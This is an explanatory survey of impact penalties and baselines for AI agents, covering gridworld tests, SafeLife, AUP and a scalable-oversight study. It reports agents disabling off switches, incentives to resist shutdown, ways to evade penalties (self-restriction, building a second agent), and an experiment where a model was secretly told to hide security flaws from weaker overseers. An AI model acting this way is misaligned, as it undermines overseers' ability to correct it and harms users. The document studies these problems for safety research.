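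Krakovna later saw this as a fault in the task reward. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she says the agent should earn a reward for every step on which the vase is intact. If that reward were 3 per step, putting the vase back would lose 3 to avoid a penalty of $\beta$, so the agent would keep the vase safe as long as $\beta$ was below 3. The original reward also led the agent, in the first version of the test, to keep putting the vase back and rescuing it again for more reward, until she changed the layout so that it could no longer catch up with the vase. She concedes that better task rewards take more work to specify, and she no longer thinks all offsetting is bad.

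*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes another proposal, which penalises the change in deviation at each step, calculated as $\gamma$ times the new deviation minus the old one. As with potential-based rewards, these terms cancel over an episode, leaving only the discounted deviation of the final state. With the inaction baseline, the agent still has an incentive to offset, because a vase that is broken at the end, as it would have been had the agent done nothing, counts as no deviation.

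### Ways to measure the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues compared three deviation measures. The first two use reachability. If the agent needs $N$ steps to get from state $x$ to state $y$ by the best route, the reachability $R(x;y)$ is the expected value of $\gamma_r^N$. When the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R(x;y)$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$.

Unreachability is $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the present state to the baseline state. It cannot distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones. For example, if a room contains two vases and both are intact in the baseline state, breaking one gives an unreachability of 1, and so does breaking both.

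Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all possible states $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(s'_t;x_i)-R(s_t;x_i)\big]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative difference counts as zero.

Breaking one vase rules out two of the four states, which gives a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both rules out three, which gives 0.75. Attainable utility uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. For each function, it compares the best return the agent could earn from the present state with the best it could earn from the baseline. Relative reachability as defined counts only losses, while attainable utility normally counts gains as well, but either measure can be defined with or without gains.

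### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues ran the experiments on small grids using Q-learning, averaged results over 20 random seeds, and chose $\beta$ from eight values between 0.1 and 300. On their scale, 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the result of the unsafe behaviour. In a third test, which had no conveyor belt, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Taking the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while taking a slightly longer one leaves it movable.

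| Test (score with no penalty) | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (0.8) | Unreachability | Passes | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase (0.98) | Unreachability or relative reachability, discounted | Passes | 0 | Passes |
| Vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | Passes | Passes | Passes |
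| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Attainable utility, losses only | Passes | Mixed | Passes |
| Vase | Relative reachability or attainable utility, gains and losses | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box (0) | Unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

They chose the $\beta$ with the highest score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, this exaggerates the successes but makes the failures more convincing. No tested strength prevented interference or offsetting, because neither behaviour reduces the agent's task reward. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it moves the sushi, so even a tiny penalty determines whether it does.

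Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test by accident. Moving the dish off the belt doesn't bring back the starting state, in which the dish was at the beginning of the belt. The penalty is therefore at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. In the interview, Krakovna calls this an artefact of the small grid. A similar problem explains the zeros for the box. The agent can't restore the starting position whichever way it pushes the box, so unreachability gives it no reason to prefer the harmless push.

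The inaction baseline passes the vase test when the measure is undiscounted and counts only losses. An agent with an intact vase can still break it, so it has lost no options compared with the world where the vase is broken. With a discount factor of 0.99, a broken vase five steps away has a reachability of only 0.95. The penalty is small, but it recurs at every step, and the agent has no task reward left to outweigh it. In some runs, an agent penalized only for losses in attainable utility avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning.

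Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests with the stepwise inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses also passed them with the inaction baseline, but it ignores every change that the agent could reverse, however slowly.

### The off switch

In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent can reach its goal before the episode ends only if it disables an off switch. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent did not disable the switch under any version of the penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With inaction as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains.

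The inaction baseline that lets the diner eat also treats the agent's shutdown as the normal course of events, so staying on counts as a change. In the baseline the agent is off and can reach nothing, so by staying on it gains options and loses none. A penalty on losses is therefore zero, while a penalty on gains discourages the agent from staying on. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder improvements people would welcome. The effect on shutdown also depends on the details of the test, and it did not hold in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

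Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed attainable utility into a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises both gains and losses. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best return that the agent could expect on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then receives

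$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The auxiliary rewards in their gridworlds were random numbers between 0 and 1 for each state, so they contained no information about which side effects people would mind. The idea is that breaking things or getting stuck affects many goals at once, probably including the ones people care about. The experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, but five were enough to protect the box.

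Turner and colleagues tested the design choices separately by changing one at a time. The first column covers two tests, one with the box and one with a person whom the agent should not bump into. In the last column's test, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not stop the pallet.

| Method | Box and person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
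| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability (inaction, losses only) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The pattern matches Krakovna and colleagues' results except for the starting-state baseline, which fails the off-switch test here. Penalty strength may explain part of the difference. Turner and colleagues used $\lambda=0.67$ and report that the starting-state version leaves the switch alone only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best strength. All the AUP versions in the table plan ahead with a perfect model of the grid. A version without a model compared only the next step and failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect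 of disabling the switch.

An agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every auxiliary return is zero. The numerator then equals the denominator, so the penalty is exactly $\lambda$, which is more than the goal's reward of 1.

The auxiliary rewards also have an arbitrary zero. Adding a constant $b$ to one of them raises all its $Q$-values by $b/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels in the numerator but not in the denominator. At Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, the original values can't exceed 250, and adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises each value by 250. The denominator therefore at least doubles, so the penalty for any action that doesn't end the episode falls by at least half. Turner and colleagues prove that the shift cancels if the denominator is also a difference from doing nothing, such as the penalty for a mild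 action.

### When the baseline is random

In these small grids, the agent's inaction always leads to the same future. In most environments it could lead to many, so the baseline is a random variable, as Naiff and Goel note. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test environment with this property, built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells come to life or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The test measures how much it damages fragile green patterns nearby, which don't affect its reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random.

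To measure side effects in an episode of $t$ steps, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level for $t$ steps without the agent. They record the next 1,000 states from this run and another 1,000 following the agent's own episode. For each type of cell, they work out how often it occupies each position in the two sets. They then calculate the earth-mover distance, which is the least amount of moving needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other. Even when the agent has done nothing, random cells produce a distance of about 10% of their average number. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of states.

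Averaging over possible futures is suitable for testing an agent, but training on the average could bring back interference. Krakovna gives the example of a person with a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. In the averaged baseline, the sushi is 90% present. If the person does walk in, letting them eat it deviates from the baseline by 0.9, while hiding the sushi deviates by only 0.1. The agent should instead compare the world with what would have happened that day. Researchers can do this in a simulator by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna doesn't know how to do it in the real world.

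Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simpler penalty of $\lambda$ for each cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners, it reduced damage to green patterns, but performance also fell somewhat. In levels with spawners, the agents interfered. The table shows the results for removing patterns in these levels, with side effects measured relative to the largest possible.

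| Penalty | Task completed | Steps taken | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The change of 0.09 without a penalty is about what random variation alone would produce. With a penalty, agents wiped out nearly all the yellow patterns, because every new cell was a change from the starting state. They preferred destroying a spawner to letting it create anything.

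In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP on SafeLife with just one auxiliary reward. They trained a network to compress each view of the grid into a single number and used that number as the reward. A second network learned the returns the agent could earn from this reward. The results below are relative to PPO trained on the task reward alone.

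| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |

AUP most clearly outperformed the simple starting-state penalty near spawners, where the starting-state agent wandered and usually earned no reward. In two of the three tasks without spawners, that agent had fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. Green patterns in tasks without spawners rarely change by themselves, so their starting state is close to what would have existed without the agent.

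The figures for AUP vary considerably between sets of levels. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings had just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many, and earned 98% as much reward. Turner and colleagues mostly tested agents on their training levels, but AUP also had fewer side effects than PPO when every episode took place in a new level. Increasing the number of auxiliary rewards to four or eight led to poor performance, which the researchers could not explain. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving, since doing nothing always has a penalty of zero under this baseline.

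### Language-model agents

Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other, which means $10^{18}$ pairs in an environment with a billion states. A language model that edits software or browses the web has no list of states, and nobody can run a copy of the internet without the model. AUP needs less, but it still requires learned returns for each auxiliary reward.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to such agents by comparing possible actions instead of states. A main model proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score $U(s,a)$. Several weaker models, the overseers, score the same actions, and $q_i(s,a)$ is the score from overseer $i$. One of the actions, $a_0$, is the reference action, a cautious option such as doing nothing or handing over to a person. The system chooses the action with the highest value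 of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The main novelty is that the strength of the penalty changes during use. After each action, the system learns the loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, or something in between. It then updates the strength:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept and $\eta$ is a step size. Harm makes the system more cautious, and harmless actions make it less so.

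The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. The total change in $\lambda$ is $\eta$ times the amount by which the total loss exceeds its target. Above some strength $\bar\lambda$, the system always chooses the reference action. As long as that action is harmless, $\lambda$ then falls again, so it can never rise more than one step above $\bar\lambda$. The average loss up to time $t$ is therefore at most

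$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks. For example, with $\alpha=0.05$, $\eta=0.3$, $\lambda_0=0$ and $\bar\lambda=1.8$, the average loss over 300 actions can't exceed 7.3%. The proof assumes that the reference action never causes a loss, that the overseers score every other action differently from it, and that the system observes the true loss each time. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in observing the loss weaken the bound only slightly.

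The experiment tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, using up to 4, 8 or 12 turns, and the system treated longer work as more useful. Half the time, on average, the model had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the longest patch. The shortest patch, which served as the reference, was always clean. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

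For comparison, the last column shows how many problems a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the shortest and longest patches, with the odds set so that it deployed the same share of flawed patches. These figures are calculated from the first and last rows.

| Target $\alpha$ | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
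| Always the shortest patch | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the longest patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The system stayed close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers could recognise flawed patches, because the guarantee would hold even if their scores were random. Useful overseers should help the system solve more problems for the same share of flaws, and these overseers added only about one to four solved problems out of 300.

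Penalising differences in both directions may be part of the reason. Suppose ten overseers each give a hasty but clean reference patch 0.6, a thorough clean patch 0.9 and a flawed patch 0.5. The total penalty is 3 for the thorough patch and 1 for the flawed one. In AUP, penalising gains discourages an agent from acquiring power or avoiding shutdown. A high score from a safety reviewer is not that kind of gain, so there is less reason to penalise it.

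Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the reference action, including the patch with the highest average score from the overseers. With a target of 10%, the share of flawed patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. They conclude that the method doesn't need an ideal reference. But the updates push this share towards the target whichever reference the developer chooses, so the test doesn't show whether the choice affects how many problems the system solves. Some of these references could themselves be flawed patches, and then the proof no longer applies.

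In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which counts ethical violations such as theft and deception. These games have no option to do nothing, so the reference was whichever available action another copy of the model judged to have the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the reference was harmless by definition. With a target of 10%, the penalty reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in another. Rewards also fell, from 54 to 49 in the first game and from 435 to 332 in the second.

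Adjusting the penalty during use helps most when conditions change. In a variant of the software test, the chance of a secret instruction rose from 20% to 80% partway through. With a target of 5%, the new method deployed flawed patches 6.1% of the time during the dangerous period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote among the overseers with a threshold that also adapted. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-strength AUP in a gridworld where the risk of harming animals varied with the seasons. With harm rates near 23% for both, the adaptive method earned a reward of 70 and AUP earned 62.

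The same rule makes the method unsuitable for rare disasters, as its designers acknowledge. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a flawed patch raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each clean one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean patches cancel the effect of one flawed patch. A long run without harm makes the system steadily less cautious, until it causes harm again or the penalty disappears.

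## Whether doing nothing is a safe point of comparison

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the gridworld tests because it discouraged both interference and offsetting. However, it misses the delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. When the vase hits the ground, the agent incurs no penalty because its latest action made no difference; the vase was already falling. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. They compare a forecast from the present state with one from the baseline state, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it lets go.

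### Effects already set in motion

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives two examples in which forecasts are not enough. In one, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. Lindner and colleagues add a vase that the wind will knock over if the door stays open. The forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterward does not reduce that penalty, because on the next step the baseline already includes the open door and its consequences.

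In the other example, a car has to drive along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed without further action. A pedestrian is crossing ahead of it at a red light. Suppose a difference in whether the pedestrian gets hurt counts as 10, and ignore all other effects.

| Baseline | Drive through the red light | Brake, wait and drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with forecasts | 10 | 20 |
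| Inaction since the start | 10 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, accelerating incurs a penalty of 10 because the forecast then includes the collision. Braking changes the forecast again and adds another 10. If the penalty counted only losses, braking would add nothing, but the total would be 10 whether or not the car braked, so the car would have no reason to stop. The baseline from the start gives it a reason because it compares the outcome with that of a parked car, which would have hurt nobody.

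But this baseline also led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Braking, closing the door and putting the vase back all undo the agent's own earlier actions. People accept an open door as a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase off the belt was the purpose of the task. Neither baseline contains this information, so each either permits all offsetting or discourages all of it.

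Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. Within that period, the agent has a reason to close the door. Afterwards, it has no reason to undo the changes it made, which is useful because people may have made decisions that depend on them. But effects that appear after the period ends are still not penalized, so the designer has to know roughly how long the relevant effects take.

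### Repairing the task reward or restarting the baseline

Krakovna prefers to keep the baseline from the start and fix the task reward by rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done, as she later described in the interview. She argues that it is reasonable to expect the task reward to specify what the agent should achieve, even though nobody can list everything it should avoid.

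If designers can't write such a reward, they could restart the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the comparison world would begin with the vase off the belt, so putting it back would count as a deviation. The agent that goes shopping earns nothing until it reaches the shop, so it would still have a reason to close the door on the way. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. A small reward for each step towards the shop would restart the baseline with the door open.

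A baseline that forecasts inaction from the start also complicates training, because it depends on how much time has passed, while standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action. Krakovna suggests picking one state at random from the forecast and using it throughout, which requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Alternatively, the program could calculate a single penalty at the outset by comparing forecasts of the agent's whole policy and of inaction, but this requires a model of what every action does.

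Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding every state in which the task is done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. In the earlier vase example, the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step while the vase is intact. If it also receives a reward of 3 per step for the intact vase, it will accept up to 2 more per step in penalties for other damage to keep the vase intact. Many tasks, such as running a factory, also have no state that counts as done.

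The third objection is that the agent now has a reason to resist being switched off. With a single reward for the rescue, it would lose nothing if it were shut down afterwards. With a reward of 3 per step, a shutdown ten steps before the end means it misses 30 in rewards and avoids 10 in penalties, a net loss of 20. This loss arises because rewards and penalties implicitly count as zero once the episode ends. If the designer kept counting the vase's condition after the shutdown, in both the reward and the penalty, the agent would lose nothing as long as the vase was safe without it, but it would still resist if the vase needed guarding.

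Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The vase's survival would be protected because it results from the vase being off the belt, but the open door would not be, because it comes before the goal. The researchers leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal.

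### When inaction causes the harm

All these repairs assume that doing nothing is harmless, but a driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. Using a baseline of doing nothing from the start doesn't always help either, since the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

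An unsafe baseline makes the harmful outcome free and the safe one expensive. Suppose the auxiliary returns in attainable utility preservation (AUP) add up to 100 if the car stays on the road and to 1 if it crashes. When inaction means a crash, the penalty for steering is

$$\lambda\,\frac{|100-1|}{1}=99\lambda$$

When inaction is safe, the penalty for crashing is only $\lambda\times 99/100=0.99\lambda$. The formula divides by the value of doing nothing, so the penalty for avoiding a crash is 100 times the penalty for causing one. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for steering, but a driver who let the car crash would still receive no penalty.

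The forecasts have a similar fault. They are calculated as if the agent takes one action and then does nothing. When a robot jumps, the forecast leaves out the movements it would make to land, so every jump is predicted to end in a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest calculating the forecast as if the agent continues with its current policy. For the baseline, experts could write a policy that is known to be safe, but this takes time and is not always possible. Lindner and colleagues consider finding a safe baseline an open problem that researchers must solve before such penalties can be used for continuous control.

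### Small actions with large effects

In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until two futures have little in common. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Almost every action therefore has an enormous impact compared with doing nothing. A strong penalty on impact makes the agent do nothing, while a weak one lets it act but doesn't distinguish real harm from random variation. The problem gets worse as the agent predicts consequences more accurately, because it foresees more of these differences.

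Describing the world more coarsely helps only a little, since even a coarse description includes the weather. Lindner and colleagues take up a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single futures. Suppose it rains in a city on 30% of days, and moving a chair today scrambles the weather a year from now. In two simulated futures, one with the chair moved and one without, the weather on a given day will differ with probability $2\times0.3\times0.7$, or 42%. The probability of rain is 30% in both cases, so a penalty on changes in probability would be zero, but a plan that raised the chance of rain to 90% would still be penalized.

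This doesn't have to bring back the interference that an averaged baseline caused in the earlier sushi example, as long as the comparison is between two forecasts made at the same time rather than between a forecast and what actually happened. A plan to leave the sushi alone keeps the chance that someone eats it at 10%, while a plan to hide it whenever someone comes in lowers the chance to zero, so only the second plan has an impact. When Lindner and colleagues wrote, they knew of no penalty that put this idea into practice.

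### Paying to have fewer options

Armstrong argued in reply to Krakovna that the stepwise baseline makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. His argument also covers the other two baselines.

In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button, eight moves away. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for the first time it stands on a red button. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue one passes within three squares of it before leading away to a distance of seven. Under AUP, a move that changes the distance to the red button from $n$ to $m$ squares has a penalty of $|\gamma^n-\gamma^m|$, leaving out the division in the full formula. The penalties for the steps towards the red button add up to $\gamma^3-\gamma^7$,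 and so do the penalties for the steps away from it.

Suppose the robot can stop itself from moving south for a number of turns without using up a move, and that it can enter the red button's square only from the north. If it blocks itself for 15 turns, it would need 16 moves to reach the red button. It incurs a penalty of $\gamma^7-\gamma^{16}$ once. During the walk, its position doesn't affect how soon it could reach the red button, so it incurs no further penalty. The table uses a reward of 1 for the blue button and a discount factor of 0.9.

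| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the blue button | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Block moves south, then walk | 0.43 | 0.29 | +0.14 |

The robot would accept a loss of up to 0.14 for the ability to restrict itself, even though it never intended to visit the red button and the restriction therefore changes only what it could have done.

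If the baseline is the starting state or inaction since the start, the comparison robot stays seven squares from the red button. The real robot is then penalized by $|\gamma^n-\gamma^7|$ at every step, where $n$ is the number of moves it needs to reach the button. These penalties add up to 0.94 on the direct route. The robot could avoid them by making sure it always needed exactly seven moves to reach the button.

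Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the problem to the deviation measure, not to resetting the baseline at every step. AUP measures how well the agent could do if it tried, which depends on the actions available to it. If the penalty depends only on the states being compared, as with the SafeLife penalty for each changed cell, it is an ordinary reward function and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. Armstrong adds that this consistency is partly a matter of definition. If we say the blocked robot is in a new state where moving south has no effect, it no longer counts as restricting its actions, but it still has a reason to enter that state.

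A commenter on the post suggests that an outside program could calculate the penalty as if the robot still had all its actions. In the example, this would restore the penalty of 0.50. But the calculation would then also leave out real losses of ability, such as a robot breaking its own legs, which we might otherwise expect a side-effect penalty to count.

Naiff and Goel describe another way, also from Armstrong, for an agent to get around penalties on its own options. An agent penalized for gaining abilities can build a second agent that has those abilities and acts independently. A penalty based on features of the world, such as air pressure in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai, avoids this problem because it counts changes to those features whichever agent causes them.

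### What happens by default and what ought to happen

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Adam Shimi asked whether the baseline itself should have a value. In some examples the baseline describes a good outcome that the agent should preserve, but in others, such as the collision with the pedestrian, it describes a bad one that the agent should change.

Krakovna answered that the baseline describes what happens by default. It is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen would require human input for each new environment, which researchers on side effects try to avoid. Shimi replied that some defaults still seem worse than others, since doing nothing feels different when it kills someone than when it doesn't. Krakovna thought part of that difference came from the word "killing". If an agent is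 never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

That answer is convincing for an agent that was never deployed, but it doesn't settle the question for one already in use. An automatic driver that does nothing leaves the car with no driver, whereas a person would be driving if it had never been installed. Lindner and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote, noting that Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline was a world without the agent. Later researchers replaced it with a world in which the agent is present but inactive, which is easier to simulate. The two baselines differ most when people rely on the agent.

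Shimi also suggested comparing both possible next states with the current one. Hitting the pedestrian would then be a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but objected that it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent's attainable returns are 100 while it is running and 0 once it is off, and its operators will switch it off unless it resists.

| Compared with | Deviation if it allows shutdown | Deviation if it resists |
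|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 100 |
| The current state | 100 | 0 |

Turner suggested replacing inaction with a simpler, "dumber" policy that does what would normally happen. For a car, this might mean staying in lane and slowing down. AUP would then improve on the simple policy without departing far from it, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model near its reference policy. This would prevent the crash, but someone has to decide that the simple policy is good enough. So for tasks that need continuous control, designers can't avoid Shimi's question entirely. They have to choose a default because it is acceptable, not just because it would happen anyway.

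### Grading harm with two reference values

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses the world without the agent as its baseline, but to judge results instead of penalising changes. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the expected return, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. An agent is harmful if it achieves less than this. An agent that makes large changes for the better isn't harmful by this definition, though it might be under a side-effect penalty.

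A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline value, so a second reference is necessary to tell accidents from catastrophes. Theorists often use the best or worst possible result. But falling short of the best may still be an improvement on having no agent, and the worst is what a malicious agent would bring about. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with an agent that pursues some other goal and destroys what people value as a by-product. They therefore use the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description in some programming language, independent of what the designer wants. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

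$$V\le V^\emptyset-\eta\,(V^\emptyset-V^\perp)$$

In their numerical example, the world is a point on a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Rewards are highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. Past human activity has brought the world close to the high-reward square, and at each step without the agent, the world has an 80% chance of moving one square closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from the improvement people would go on to make. The orthogonal value is zero, because a path chosen without information about the two squares is as likely to be near one as near the other.

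An agent that freezes the world exactly as it is achieves 4.1, so it loses $3.7/7.8$, or 47%, of the distance between the two references. It would have no impact when measured against a starting-state baseline, but here it does serious harm because it ends all further progress.

With two reference values, the measured loss also doesn't depend on where the reward scale puts its zero. If we add 1 to every reward, each value rises by 10. The baseline value becomes 17.8, the orthogonal value 10 and the frozen world's value 14.1, but the loss is still 47%. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the loss either. One reference value is enough to tell whether the agent did harm, but we need a second to measure the size of the harm independently of the units.

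Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks, to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe. Suppose people have spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can contain any of 440 kinds of block. A very short Python program can describe a world in which every cell is random, and an equally simple one can describe a world of empty air, but neither world contains a city. A program that described parks and buildings would almost certainly have to be longer. The same reasoning suggests that a simple world won't contain what the designer most detests, such as a city of spider-shaped buildings, so the orthogonal value is well above the worst case.

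This argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect all common ones to lead to the same conclusion, but they leave the deeper reason open.

A more practical limitation is that $V$ is an average. Suppose an agent achieves a value of 10 in 99% of cases and destroys everything, for a value of 0, in the remaining 1%. Its average is 9.9, above the baseline value of 7.8, so by this definition its performance is not catastrophic to any degree. Because the definition evaluates a way of designing agents across all possible outcomes, gains in ordinary cases can outweigh a rare disaster.

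### Handing every decision to a person

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a related baseline in 2021. In her setting, the AI can either act or delegate the decision to a human user at each step. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. For a self-driving car, delegating means a person drives, so the baseline doesn't include the crash that inaction would cause.

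Kosoy uses this baseline in what she calls the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. Let $V^{\text{user}}_\upsilon$ and $V^{\text{AI}}_\upsilon$ be the expected results, as the user would value them, if the world is as hypothesis $\upsilon$ describes. Whenever we choose to measure the outcome, the average shortfall must be small:

$$\mathbb{E}_\upsilon\Big[\big(V^{\text{user}}_\upsilon-V^{\text{AI}}_\upsilon\big)_+\Big]\le\epsilon$$

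The plus sign means that a negative shortfall counts as zero, so gains under one hypothesis can't offset losses under another. Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses about the user's wishes equally likely. The user alone would achieve 5 under either, while the AI would achieve 9 under one and 3 under the other. The AI's average of 6 is above the user's 5, but its average shortfall is 1, so it violates the principle if $\epsilon$ is less than 1. Within a single hypothesis, good outcomes can still offset ordinary bad luck, so the principle doesn't fully solve the problem of rare disasters.

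An AI can always satisfy this principle by delegating everything. To do better, Kosoy suggests a form of quantilization in which the user's own behaviour is the reference policy. The AI chooses among things the user might do over a short period and prefers those after which the user reports a better chance of success. If the user would have a 0.1% chance of being deceived or otherwise corrupted in that period, an AI that picks from the best tenth keeps that chance to at most 1%. The short periods matter because people often expect to fail at a hard task eventually but seldom within the next few hours. Kosoy accepts that this restriction may make the AI less capable.

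Using a human baseline also requires assumptions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains those behind one of Kosoy's earlier results, which guarantees that an AI avoids irreversible mistakes and approaches the best possible performance. The person and the AI must have the same actions available and take turns, as if they shared a keyboard. The person must avoid irreversible mistakes and at least sometimes choose the best action. Someone with half a second to take over a fast-moving car may not meet these conditions. An AI that runs thousands of tasks at once would also have nobody to delegate most of them to.

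### Measurement and judgement

Some of these reference points require facts that we can find out, and others require a decision about what is good. Most require both.

| Reference point | What we have to find out | What we have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction, stepwise or from the start | What would happen if the agent did nothing | Which differences matter |
| Simpler default policy | What the policy would lead to | Whether the policy is acceptable, and which differences matter |
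| No deployment | How people fare without the agent | How good those results are |
| Always delegating | How the user performs alone | How good the results are to the user |
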